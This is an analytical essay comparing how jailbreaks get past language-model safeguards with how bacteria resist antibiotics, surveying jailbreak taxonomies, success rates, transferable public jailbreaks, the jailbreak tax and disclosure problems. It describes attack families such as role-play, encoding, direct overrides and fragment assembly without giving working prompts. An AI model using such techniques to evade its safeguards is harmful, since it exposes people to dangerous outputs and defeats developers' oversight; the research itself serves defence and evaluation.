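A mechanism carries over only if the same causal step fails in the drug and the safeguard, not merely if both stop working. For inactivation, the safeguard must have lost its ability to work, while for target alteration it must still work but have failed to recognise a changed request. People would skip this test in the watchman example because the labels are so easy to apply there.

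The remedy must carry over. Doctors can protect some penicillins from a β-lactamase by giving them with a second drug that disables the enzyme. The second drug would not help against bacteria that resist penicillin by altering its target. If a jailbreak matches a mechanism, the remedy for that mechanism should suggest a defence that works for the same reason. A match that passes only the other two tests may still describe the jailbreak correctly, but it does not suggest a defence.

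Gentner's account also suggests why the mapping could be missing from the literature even if it is sound. People seldom notice an analogy between things that look different. In one experiment described in *Analogy*, participants had to argue persuasively about a scenario that matched the plot of a film they had seen. 70% used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not. Spam that changes its spelling looks a little like a mutating microbe, which may be why it attracted biological comparisons early.

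### A trial on email spam

Spam is a good place to try the tests because its old tricks are public and obsolete. Brian Hayes's 2007 American Scientist essay, *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?*, reports that people often call the contest between spammers and filters an arms race. Hayes prefers "an immunological metaphor", in which a host and its pathogens must both keep adapting to survive. Most spam fails, just as most microbes die, but spammers find a million messages worth sending for a handful of replies. The two metaphors are less different than they sound, since *Towards a Systematic View on Cybersecurity Ecology* treats the arms race as itself a biological idea, found between predators and prey and between parasites and hosts.

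Hayes mostly compares the spam filter to an immune system rather than a drug. The exception is the early filters, which used hand-written rules. A rule might reject any message with "Free softwares!!" in the subject line, but spammers could then write "Cheap softwares!!" instead. Hayes likens writing such rules to making a separate antibiotic for every infection. Later filters learned from examples which words marked a message as spam, and Hayes compares these words to epitopes, the parts of a microbe that the immune system recognises. *AgentAntibody* (2026) also uses the word "epitope" for what its defence learns about attacks on AI agents. A drug cannot learn, so in the four-mechanism version a retrained filter has to count as a new drug.

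The roles in antimicrobial resistance map easily onto spam filtering. The filter is the drug, the message is the microbe, and the words the filter scores are the drug's target. Sending a message to the spam folder corresponds to killing the microbe, and the spammer's reuse of a message corresponds to inheritance.

Misspelling fits target alteration very well. A filter that had learned to block "Viagra" might have no score for "V1agra", even though it was working normally and had processed the whole message. Customers still had to be able to understand the altered word. Hayes discusses a web page's count of 62,424 spellings made by swapping similar-looking characters, which rose to more than 600 quintillion when extra characters could go anywhere. Most of the larger number would be unreadable, and Hayes accepts a figure of at least a million usable spellings. A bacterium is limited in the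 same way, because a drug's target must still function after it is altered.

But the disguised spellings gave spam little resistance to the filter. In the 88,324 spam messages Hayes received over three years, the ordinary spellings were by far the most common, and the filter caught nearly all the messages however they spelled the word. Hayes also reports the programmer Paul Graham's argument that disguises make spam easier to spot, because few honest correspondents put digits in the middle of words. Antibiotics offer no obvious parallel, since mutations in gyrase don't usually help ciprofloxacin bind to it.

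The remedy carries over, at least for a while. Developers can update a filter to catch the new spellings, much as chemists can redesign a drug to fit an altered target. Guerra and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. The release of January 2007 had the best-matching rules for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. They infer that spammers noticed and changed tactics. The drop alone does not prove this, because developers write rules for spam they have already seen, and the rules would go out of date if spam changed for any other reason. The histories of single techniques are better evidence, but they are mixed. One kind of forged message identifier fell from 23% of spam to 1% after a release began to detect it, while illegal characters in subject lines rose from 1%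 to 5%.

Bypass has a reasonable match in a spam fad that was new in 2007, putting the whole message in an image. A text filter could work perfectly on any words that came with the image, but the sales pitch no longer depended on them. The remedy is the same as it would be in medicine, to block the second route as well, here by analysing images. The image could also be called an altered form of the same pitch, and a similar dispute exists over MRSA. The test used there is whether the original target is still present and open to attack. That test supports calling image spam bypass only when the message also contains ordinary text.

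The best candidate for inactivation is a trick called Bayesian poison, after the statistical method behind the filters. Spammers added innocent text to their messages. When a filter caught such a message and learned from it, it treated the innocent words as slightly more suspicious, and it might eventually block legitimate mail. This damages the filter, but only after it has caught the message. The match with inactivation is poor because an inactivated drug no longer harms the microbe, while a poisoned filter can still catch spam as it starts to block its owner's legitimate mail. Hayes compares the result to an allergy or an autoimmune disease, which is a closer match.

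The same innocent text could also dilute a message, and dilution sounds like reduced accumulation. Graham's filter combined the scores of two words, a and b, as

combined score = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)),

and the formula extends to more words in the same way. Two words that each score 0.9 give a combined score of about 0.99, almost certainly spam. Add two words that score 0.1, and it falls to 0.5. Something has fallen below an effective level, but it is the evidence in the message. In a bacterium with an efflux pump, what falls is the amount of drug. The filter had processed every word at full strength, so the causal step is nearer to poor binding, and the message belongs with the misspellings under target alteration. The remedy does not separate the two classes here. Lowering the filter's threshold would catch more diluted messages at the cost of more legitimate mail, much as a higher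 dose brings more side effects, but a higher dose can help against a poorly binding target as well as against a pump.

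## The case for classes made for jailbreaks

Inactivation and reduced accumulation had no good match among the spammers' tricks, and any classification borrowed from another field is likely to leave such gaps. Researchers who study jailbreaks have mostly made their own classes instead, based on how jailbreaks act on language models. Their work amounts to a rival approach, though they were not arguing against the four mechanisms.

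### Two causes in training

The best-known account of this kind is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. In pretraining, a chatbot learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

A model's safety training can conflict with its training to predict text or follow instructions, a problem Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. An attacker words a harmful request so that refusing it would go strongly against that other training, and the model sometimes complies.

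The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a request written in a form that its safety training never included, and answer it instead of refusing.

More examples of refusal could fill a gap in what safety training covers, but they would not remove a conflict between objectives, because the developer wants the model to be helpful as well as safe. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve either problem, because the conflict comes from what training rewards and a larger model may gain more abilities that safety training doesn't cover. They conclude that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. If a filter is much simpler than the model, attackers can use any form of request that the model can interpret and the filter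 can't.

To test the theory, the researchers used the two weaknesses to design new attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They first tried the attacks on 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, then tried the best ones on 317 more requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. The new attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 in the first set. One attack stopped producing restricted answers altogether when the researchers reversed the instructions it relied on, so the content of those instructions mattered, not just their odd appearance.

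Those models are long out of date, and the researchers counted an answer as a success if it was on topic, even if it was inaccurate. The results are still reasonable evidence for the theory, because the theory led the researchers to attacks that worked. But an attack can work for a reason its designer didn't have in mind. Wei and colleagues say only that safety training had probably left out the unusual inputs they used.

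Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, restate the two weaknesses as regions of the training data. Call the pretraining text P. Developers also use a much smaller set of preference data, which teaches the model which answers people want. Call the helpful responses in it H and the harmful ones X. Some responses are both, so the two sets overlap. Then

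competing objectives = H ∩ X (the overlap)

mismatched generalisation = P − (H ∪ X) (the pretraining text that the preference data does not cover).

Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for parts of X that contain too few examples. The model has had some training to refuse such requests, but a small alteration can get past that training. A fourth class, mixed attacks, combines techniques from at least two of the others. The researchers prefer this classification to sorting attacks by how someone builds the prompt, because it identifies the deficiency in the model.

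In this scheme, the class of an attack depends on the model as well as the prompt. If a developer adds a few examples of an unfamiliar kind of request to the preference data, the same prompt may move from mismatched generalisation to lack of robustness, or stop working. Resistance mechanisms also depend on both the bacterium and the drug, since a β-lactamase inactivates only drugs whose β-lactam ring it can open. But a microbiologist can isolate the enzyme and observe what it does, whereas an outsider trying to classify a jailbreak usually can't inspect the training data. Peláez-González and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

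### The MLCommons taxonomy

MLCommons bases its classes on the prompt, which an outsider can usually inspect. Its earlier *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper*, from October 2025, had looser classes for template-based, encoding-based and optimisation-based attacks. The first two describe what a prompt looks like and the third describes how the attacker found it, so one attack could easily belong to two classes.

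In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (February 2026), Maple, Tapwal and colleagues replaced that grouping with a taxonomy that classifies attacks only by how the attacker manipulates a single prompt. It has four families, eight categories and seventeen lowest-level classes.

| Family | What the attacker does | Categories |
|---|---|---|
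| Perturbation | changes the surface of the request but keeps its meaning | plain perturbations, made by hand for one prompt; transfer perturbations, made for reuse on many |
| Encoding Abuse | changes how the text is represented or formatted | encoding and Unicode tricks, which change the characters or code that represent the text; wrappers and schemas, which put the request inside a structured format |
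| Overt Carriers | openly tells the model to behave differently | direct overrides, which tell it to set its rules aside; role-play and templates, which give it a character or a new set of rules |
| Composition & Ordering | arranges the parts of the prompt | context framing, which surrounds the request with a harmless-looking setting; fragment assembly, which has the model combine pieces |

The leaves are narrower. Plain perturbations, for instance, divide into small character edits and rewording of phrases. Each prompt goes into one leaf, according to its dominant mechanism. The current version of the taxonomy has no place for a prompt that combines several techniques when none clearly dominates.

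Maple and colleagues drafted the families from existing knowledge, then tried to classify real attacks from research papers and practitioners' lists published between 2015 and 2025. When an attack fitted two classes or none, they first tried to sharpen the definitions, and split or merged classes only if that failed. They stopped when every attack fitted exactly one lowest-level class and the structure no longer needed changes. The perfect fit is less impressive than it sounds, because they had excluded studies that gave too little detail to place an attack and set aside combinations with no dominant mechanism.

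### The six requirements

The design had to meet six requirements, each meant to prevent a particular flaw in a test. The taxonomy covers only attacks made through a single prompt. If a test also included poisoned training data or faults in the surrounding software, nobody could tell whether the prompt had caused a failure.

The taxonomy's top level separates attacks by mechanism rather than by the harm they cause, because developers design defences against mechanisms. A class such as "policy evasion" would group encoded requests with reworded ones and hide which defence had failed.

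Each prompt must belong to only one leaf, because counting it in several classes would make the test's coverage look wider than it is and make results from different releases hard to compare. Each branch also has to divide attacks by a single criterion. If a scheme divides them by intent in one place and by format in another, a new attack may fit in both places, and two people may label it differently.

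Every category must also correspond to prompts that someone can run. Maple and colleagues give "indirect reasoning abuse" as an example of a label too abstract to test. Together, the categories must cover the main ways of getting past safeguards. Otherwise a test might consist mostly of well-publicised role-play prompts, and a model that resists those could score well while remaining vulnerable to less famous attacks.

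Maple and colleagues scored eight earlier schemes against these six requirements. None met more than three, and the scheme of Peláez-González and colleagues met one. Maple and colleagues' own taxonomy met all six, which is unsurprising because they wrote the requirements for their own benchmark and then designed the taxonomy to satisfy them. The comparison shows that the earlier schemes are poorly suited to building this kind of test, but they may still describe jailbreaks well.

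Even the perfect score is debatable. Plain and transfer perturbations differ mainly in how the attacker produced them. The same reworded sentence could be either, depending on whether a person wrote it for one prompt or a program found it while searching for wording that works on many. Someone who has only the prompt can't always tell which it is, although Maple and colleagues say that class membership should depend only on a prompt's observable properties.

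### Uses and exclusions

MLCommons says that benchmark developers need to justify their coverage, make the test reproducible and explain how models fail. A fixed set of classes helps with all of this. In the October 2026 benchmark, Maple and colleagues used attacks from all eight categories but not all seventeen leaves, so a reader knows that some leaves remain untested. They also left their only context-framing attack out of the figures because the automated judge could not assess it properly, so that category has no published result. Without shared classes, a better score in the next release could mean either more robust models or an easier mix of attacks.

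Classes also help with diagnosis. The benchmark's results differ widely between categories, and a developer whose model resists rewording but not role-play knows to work on role-play first. Classes can also reveal faults in the judging, because a judge that is accurate on average may still do badly on one family of attacks.

In these labels, though, "mechanism" means what the attacker does to the prompt, whereas in microbiology it means which condition for the drug's action has failed. A role-play prompt gets the same MLCommons label whether an input filter scored it too low or the service had no input filter, so the developer can't tell from the label alone what to repair.

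The taxonomy also deliberately leaves out attacks spread over several messages, because these depend on the earlier conversation and on how the attacker adapts, which makes them harder to label and to repeat under controlled conditions. It omits poisoned training data, hidden weaknesses planted during training and covert retraining because testing them requires different access and methods. The October benchmark also excludes changes to a model's weights. Other exclusions are attacks that switch between languages, instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs, and break-ins to the surrounding software. Maple and colleagues present these as limits on the current release and plan to extend the work to some of them.

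The taxonomy covers only changes to a request. It has no class for attacks that retrain the model, which are the attacks that best fit the reading in which the model is the microbe. It therefore can't replace the four mechanisms across all known ways to defeat safeguards, though it describes changes to requests in much more detail than they do.

### Seven families from real conversations

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) includes attacks that develop over several messages. The researchers asked 48 master's students in Rome to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, in two-hour sessions. The students had nine tasks, such as getting the model to show bias or reveal a hidden word. The researchers used the resulting 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian and averaging about three adversarial prompts each, to refine a taxonomy drawn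 from earlier work.

The taxonomy has seven families. Impersonation puts the model in a role or a fictional setting. Privilege escalation is a claim that the user has special authority or that the model is already free of its rules. Persuasion uses arguments, emotion, urgency or pressure. Cognitive overload surrounds the harmful request with so much other material, or makes the task so complicated, that the safeguards fail. Obfuscation changes the form of the text. The remaining families are goal conflict, whose name resembles "competing objectives", and data poisoning. Data poisoning here differs from the poisoned training data that MLCommons excludes, because the taxonomy covers only techniques used in prompts.

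Giarrusso and colleagues differ most from MLCommons in how they label combinations of techniques. They give a conversation every label that applies, because attackers often use several techniques together and the researchers wanted to know how well the combinations worked. They aimed to improve jailbreak detection, and any sign of an attack helps with that. In a benchmark, the same practice would count one attack several times.

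### Disagreements over classes

The schemes differ in the number of classes and in where the borders between them lie. The second column of the table below follows Wei and colleagues, except for the last row, which follows Peláez-González and colleagues.

| Kind of attack | By cause in training | MLCommons | *Guarding the Guardrails* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to characters | mismatched generalisation | Perturbation | obfuscation |
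| Request in pieces that the model combines | mismatched generalisation | Composition & Ordering | cognitive overload |
| Role-play | competing objectives | Overt Carriers | impersonation |
| Request in a harmless-looking setting | competing objectives | Composition & Ordering | impersonation |

MLCommons groups requests split into pieces with requests placed in a harmless-looking setting, because both depend on how the attacker arranges the prompt. The other two schemes separate these and instead group the harmless-looking setting with role-play, which MLCommons puts in a different family. Each grouping follows from the principle behind its scheme. But if a developer read only one scheme, their idea of which attacks are alike, and perhaps of which ones a single defence might stop, would depend on which scheme they read.

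Two classifications can both sort attacks by "mechanism" and still group them differently. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on jailbreak robustness, also defines each class by its underlying mechanism and places doubtful cases by the dominant one. Its classes include attacks that use another language model to write the prompts, attacks that use several rounds of conversation, and attacks guided by signals from inside the model. These are mostly ways of finding or delivering a jailbreak. A role-play prompt found by using another model would belong to one class in the survey and a quite different one in MLCommons's classification.

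A scheme's purpose also affects what it includes. *BELLS-O* (2026) tests systems that supervise language models. These tests require attacks that are not tied to any one model, so the paper leaves out prompts that a program has optimised against a particular target. It sorts the rest into only three categories: obfuscation of language and symbols, psychological manipulation, and manipulation of meaning and structure.

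Researchers disagree about how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. Maple and colleagues treat a jailbreak as a special case of prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides instructions the model should have followed. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, say the two overlap but neither contains the other. A harmful request sent to a model with no other instructions overrides nothing, so they would call it a jailbreak but not an injection.

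Damianakis and Psounis compared the categories of 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, and found that they mix how an attack is built with other matters, such as its goal or how it reaches the model. Their own six classes are based on which part of the text the attacker changes to influence the model's response. These parts include the apparent source of an instruction, the reason given for complying and the form the answer should take. The classes don't depend on how the attacker found the text, which avoids the difficulty with plain and transfer perturbations. But most of the thousands of attacks they labelled combined several techniques, so they too allow more than one label per attack. If the same holds for jailbreaks, the rule of one leaf per prompt makes counting easier but leaves out much of what many prompts do.

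They also tested whether the classes reflect patterns in the attacks themselves and not only in the labels. They had software group the attack texts by similarity without using the labels, and instructed it to consider how each text was built, not the request it contained. The groups agreed with the six classes about halfway between chance and a perfect match. This is decent evidence that attacks have a structure worth classifying, but it concerns prompt injections, and many other ways of dividing them remain possible.

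Defenders of these schemes can fairly reply that microbiologists also disagree about the number and borders of their classes. But even those who classify MRSA differently agree about what happens in the cell. The jailbreak schemes have less to fall back on when they conflict. They rely on the wording of prompts or on hypotheses about training, and neither reveals what happened inside the model when it answered.

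## The case that evolution is the wrong comparison

A scheme made for evolved organisms might misdescribe a contest between people, however well its labels seem to fit, because the two differ in at least four ways. Mutations arise without any aim, whereas people who write jailbreaks plan how to defeat a safeguard. Bacteria inherit resistance, but jailbreaks spread when people copy them. Resistance often slows a microbe's growth, and jailbreaks have no obvious equivalent. A drug stays the same molecule after its release, while a developer can update a safeguard for every user at once. Any of these differences could undermine the wider comparison with evolution and still leave the four classes usable.

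### Blind mutation and planned attacks

Resistance mutations arise whether or not a bacterium needs them. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed this in 1943 by growing many separate cultures of bacteria and then exposing them to a virus. The number of survivors varied widely between cultures, because in some a resistant mutant had appeared long before the virus was added and had already left many descendants. If exposure had caused the resistance, each culture should have had roughly the same number of survivors.

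Attackers know what they want, can learn from a refusal before they try again, and can choose which model to attack. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI points out that someone refused by one model will probably try several others. Attackers also differ in skill. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as a low-effort attacker.

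Yet much of the search for jailbreaks needs little foresight. FAR.AI broke known attacks into parts, used software to recombine them, and tested several hundred thousand prompts on four models. This produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models, and nobody had to know in advance why a particular combination would succeed. The process resembles variation and selection, but people chose the parts and set the goal, which makes it closer to plant breeding than to natural selection.

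The main reply to this objection is that biologists can classify a mechanism without knowing how it arose. *Glyphosate in Runoff Waters and in the Root-Zone* describes resistance to the weedkiller glyphosate as intentional in crops engineered to withstand it and unintentional in weeds that evolved it under heavy spraying. *Glyphosate Resistance of C3 and C4 Weeds under Rising Atmospheric CO2* still classes the crops with many of the weeds, under target-site resistance, because both have a version of the enzyme that glyphosate doesn't disable. By the test that put MRSA under bypass, the crops would also count as bypass, since they keep their own vulnerable enzyme and gain a resistant one from a bacterium. But that disagreement is about what happens in the cell, and it would be the same if the crops had acquired the gene by accident.

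Laboratory bacteria are a clearer example. Molecular biologists deliberately give bacteria resistance genes so that an antibiotic will kill any cells that failed to take up a piece of DNA. One of the first widely used tools for this, made in 1977, carries a gene for β-lactamase, an enzyme that opens the penicillin ring in these cells exactly as it does in a hospital infection.

Planning does affect how much the classes cover. An attacker can give up on one model and get the answer from another. None of the four classes describes this, because the attacker has not defeated the first model's safeguards. Planning may also change how common each class is. A bacterium can become resistant only through changes it survives, whereas an attacker can try hundreds of ideas that fail and lose little more than time or an account.

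### Inheritance and copying

Bacteria also pass genes to cells that are not their descendants, which weakens the contrast between inheriting and copying. These genes are often on plasmids, small pieces of DNA separate from the chromosome. *The WHO priority list of antibiotic-resistant bacteria*, a 2026 review, reports that most medically important resistance genes are on plasmids or other mobile DNA and can move between unrelated species. For example, the genes that make enterococci resistant to vancomycin have moved into *Staphylococcus aureus*.

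Jailbreaks move between people even more easily. In *Security Stress Test*, written for FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request they made plainly. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked without changes in every domain they tested, with a 100% success rate. They estimate that this attack takes about 15 minutes of effort.

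The spread of that jailbreak from its writer to other people resembles gene transfer. The jailbreak's success against the newer model is closer to cross-resistance, in which one change protects a bacterium against several drugs. Bacteria that become resistant to ciprofloxacin, for example, also resist the older drug nalidixic acid, because both drugs attack the same enzymes. Struppek and colleagues similarly infer that any updates to DeepSeek's own safeguards had left a publicly known weakness in place. One pair of models from one developer can't show how often jailbreaks carry over this way.

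A plasmid has to enter each new cell and copy itself there, while thousands of people can read the same post describing an attack. This difference matters a great deal for predicting how fast an attack will spread, but it doesn't affect how the attack is classified. Mechanism and spread are separate questions in bacteria too. β-lactamases inactivate drugs wherever the gene came from, though *The WHO priority list of antibiotic-resistant bacteria* attributes their clinical impact largely to gene transfer.

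### The cost of resistance

Resistant bacteria often grow more slowly than susceptible ones when no drug is present. *The genetic basis of the fitness costs of antimicrobial resistance* (Vogwill and MacLean, 2014) combined 77 papers covering 822 resistant mutants. Fitness was measured by growth or direct competition, with the susceptible ancestor set at 1. Mean fitness was 0.79 for bacteria with resistance mutations in the chromosome and 0.91 for bacteria that had acquired a resistance plasmid.

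Kneis, de la Cruz Barron and colleagues (2025), in *Ecology-based approach to predict no-effect antibiotic concentrations*, show how this cost determines which strain wins. Let g be the susceptible strain's growth rate without the drug, c the drug's concentration, M the lowest concentration that stops the susceptible strain, and s the cost of resistance. If the drug slows growth in proportion to its concentration and barely affects the resistant strain, then

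susceptible growth = g × (1 − c/M)

resistant growth = g × (1 − s).

The two strains grow equally fast when c = s × M, where c is the drug concentration, s is the fitness cost of resistance, and M is the concentration that stops the susceptible strain. With a fitness cost of 0.21, roughly the average for chromosomal mutations, the susceptible strain grows faster until the drug reaches about a fifth of M, and the resistant strain grows faster above that. Kneis and colleagues checked the formula on 26 strain-antibiotic pairs, and about two thirds of its predictions were within a factor of two of the measured value.

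Resistance may therefore decline when people stop using a drug. After China banned the antibiotic colistin in animal feed in 2017, resistance in *E. coli* sampled from humans fell from 19% to 5%, according to *Reversion is most likely under high mutation supply*. Similar attempts with other drugs have failed. One reason is that further mutations often restore a bacterium's growth without removing its resistance, as the 2026 review *Molecular insights into antimicrobial resistance in human bacterial pathogens* describes.

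Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse than its answers to a plain request, an effect researchers call the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, measured this effect for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. The questions were harmless, so the models would answer them without a jailbreak, and the researchers could compare accuracy with and without one. They tried ten ways of asking for the answer with each jailbreak and kept the best score, because a real attacker would also look for whatever worked best.

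When jailbroken, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%. A 33.1% loss would reduce a score of 60 out of 100 to about 40, while a 7.7% loss would reduce a score of 90 to about 83. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, so an attacker would have gained more from jailbreaking Opus 4.6 than from using Sonnet 4.5 freely.

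The loss in performance also depended on the task and the attack. Across all models, it averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that relied most on recall. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. But the strongest attack, which came from an automated search, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2% at the highest thinking setting. On the three models that Anthropic protects with its filters, this attack got past the filters on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts. Versions of the attack that got past the filters more often did no more damage to the answers than less successful versions. In bacteria, by contrast, Vogwill and MacLean found that strains with two resistance mutations were less fit on average than strains with one.

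Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model much less useful to an attacker. Their evidence is good for the models they tested, but those all come from one company and don't include newer ones such as Claude Fable 5. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters, and harmless questions may not be a perfect substitute for harmful ones.

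In both fields, the drawbacks of a method of resistance depend on more than the method itself. Nair, Andersson and Warsi (2024), in *Antibiotic resistance begets more resistance*, put 13 plasmids from clinical bacteria into one susceptible and three resistant strains of *E. coli*. Most of the plasmids slowed the susceptible strain but not the resistant ones. The drawbacks of a jailbreak similarly vary with the model.

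Bacterial resistance can fade when a drug is not in use, but that is no reason to expect unused jailbreaks to fade. A resistance gene burdens a bacterium all the time, even when no drug is present. A person can use a jailbreak for one message and leave it out of the next, and a text file of old jailbreaks takes no effort to keep. If a developer removed a safeguard for a year and then restored it, the attacks against it would not have become rarer for the reason colistin resistance did.

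None of this affects the four classes much, because even in bacteria they can't be told apart by how much resistance reduces fitness. Vogwill and MacLean found little evidence of systematic differences between biochemical mechanisms, except that resistance reduced fitness unusually sharply in mutants with very slow respiration.

### Fixed drugs and updated safeguards

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the filters overnight for every user, whereas chemists who redesign a drug can't change the doses that pharmacies have already sold. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it.

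However, companies often don't learn of a jailbreak. Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and most of their programmes require researchers to sign strict confidentiality agreements. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. An unreported or ignored jailbreak persists, as resistance does, even though the developer could have stopped it.

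Safeguards on open-weight models are more like drugs in this respect, because nobody can patch the copies already in circulation. How far safeguards differ from drugs therefore depends on how the developer releases the model.

Updates also limit how long a classification remains useful. A retrained filter counts as a new drug, so someone has to classify the attacks on it again. Microbiologists do much the same when a new drug arrives, but far less often.

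### Computer security as a closer comparison

Computer hackers also plan, copy one another's methods and face defences that companies update. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) therefore compare safety training with computer security. Three of their six parallels concern attacks on a model's safeguards.

Attacks on language models resemble memory corruption, in which an attacker's input overwrites parts of a computer's memory that it shouldn't be able to reach. Memory corruption often works because the computer keeps data and instructions in the same memory and can treat one as the other. A language model has a similar problem, since it receives the developer's instructions and the user's message as a single stream of text. The search for jailbreaks also resembles the search for zero-day exploits, which are attacks that use a flaw the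 defenders don't yet know about. Finally, developers add safety training after pretraining, much as engineers tried to secure internet routing after they had built it without security in mind.

Williams-King and colleagues conclude from the history of memory corruption that defenders can't stay ahead if new attacks take much less effort than new defences. Decades of patches did not eliminate the problem, and the lasting solution was to write programs in languages that prevent it, or to prove mathematically that a program is safe. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers find similarly principled defences for language models.

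The security comparison explains better than evolution who attacks, why patches fail and what institutions might help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, for example, want an independent body to receive reports of jailbreaks and coordinate the fixes, as a centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute has done for software flaws since 1988. But the security comparison doesn't sort individual jailbreaks by which part of a safeguard failed, so someone could accept it in full and still use the four classes to do so.

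### Attack and defence that co-evolve

Some researchers do describe AI safety in evolutionary terms. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes "safe-by-coevolution", an approach modelled on the immune system. A developer would build a test environment in which one program attacks the model and another judges whether its responses are safe. The model would learn from its failures, and the attacks would get harder as it improved. The developer would also add new attacks from the outside world to the tests.

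This is a proposal, not an experiment, and it borrows only part of evolution. Sun and colleagues say their method would keep improving one system, unlike evolutionary algorithms, in which many candidates compete and each generation replaces the last. They use "coevolution" to mean that attack and defence each adapt to the other, which doesn't require blind mutation or inheritance.

Xander Davies, who leads safeguard testing at the UK AI Security Institute, has seen such mutual adaptation in practice. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the earlier one in about 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break the later one. The team had still broken every model it had tried. Davies attributes the progress mainly to developers' effort and investment, because more capable models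 were only slightly harder to break. The same model could take about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests, because developers had concentrated on biology.

FAR.AI's summary of the talk says that attackers and defenders "co-evolve". Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, the team came up with more sophisticated attacks. More recent tests suggest that defenders can at least make attacks expensive. In the July 2026 tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, finding a universal jailbreak for the weakest model cost $58. FAR.AI estimated that finding one for either of the two models that withstood the tests would cost more than $14,000, if one existed. Days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited a universal jailbreak that had got one of those two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with cyberattacks. Investment has therefore made attacks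 more expensive without the complete redesign that Williams-King and colleagues call for, but it hasn't stopped them.

Co-evolution fairly describes this history, but it fits a host and a pathogen better than a drug and a microbe, because an antibiotic doesn't adapt. Chemists and doctors adapt by replacing the drug or changing how they use it, as developers do with safeguards. The four classes can describe how one drug fails against one microbe without describing the history of adaptation that produced either.

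## Whether disguising a request is target alteration

Misspelled spam fitted target alteration better than any other mechanism, and a disguised request to an AI model looks like the same trick. *Advancements in Technologies Targeting Horizontal Gene Transfer Routes to Control Drug Resistance* notes that an altered target binds the drug poorly but still works. Similarly, the safeguard must fail to recognise a disguised request as harmful, but the model must still understand it.

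The model has to understand a disguised request for the attack to work. If it can't, the attacker gets nothing useful, even though the safeguard missed the request. Such a disguise is like a mutation that keeps ciprofloxacin from binding to gyrase but also stops gyrase from working.

### Disguises and separate filters

A filter and the model behind it are separate, so a disguise can defeat the filter without confusing the model. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested several filters on different kinds of jailbreaks in *GuardrailAgent*. OpenAI's moderation service detected 49.2% of the jailbreaks collected from real conversations, and PromptGuard, a small filter from Meta, detected 43.8%. Neither detected any of the harmful requests written in a standard text encoding. Llama Guard 4, another Meta filter, detected every encoded request but only 54.0% of the jailbreaks from real conversations.

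PromptGuard and OpenAI's service both processed the encoded text and could still detect other jailbreaks, but they failed to recognize this one, as happens in target alteration. Llama Guard 4's success also fits this comparison, since a change at one binding site does not necessarily protect a bacterium from a drug that binds elsewhere.

These detection rates don't show that the models understood the encoded requests. Chang and colleagues chose three old models with weak safeguards, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and some of these models may have been unable to read the encoding. OpenAI's service could also have detected a jailbreak from the model's answer, so its score of zero may partly reflect confused answers that contained nothing harmful.

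The remedy carries over fairly well. Chang and colleagues built a filter, GuardrailAgent, that stores known jailbreaks. In one test, they started with an empty store and added jailbreaks that the input check missed but the output check caught. The input check's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 harmful prompts. It improved fastest on attacks that reuse a fixed template and did much worse on attacks that reword each prompt differently. Chemists would have the same trouble if a drug's target changed in a new way in every patient.

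### Rewording that exposes a request

Changing a request to get past one detector might make it easier for another to catch. Microbiologists call a similar effect collateral sensitivity, in which a bacterium that becomes resistant to one drug becomes more susceptible to another. Similarly, Graham argues that disguised spellings make spam easier to spot.

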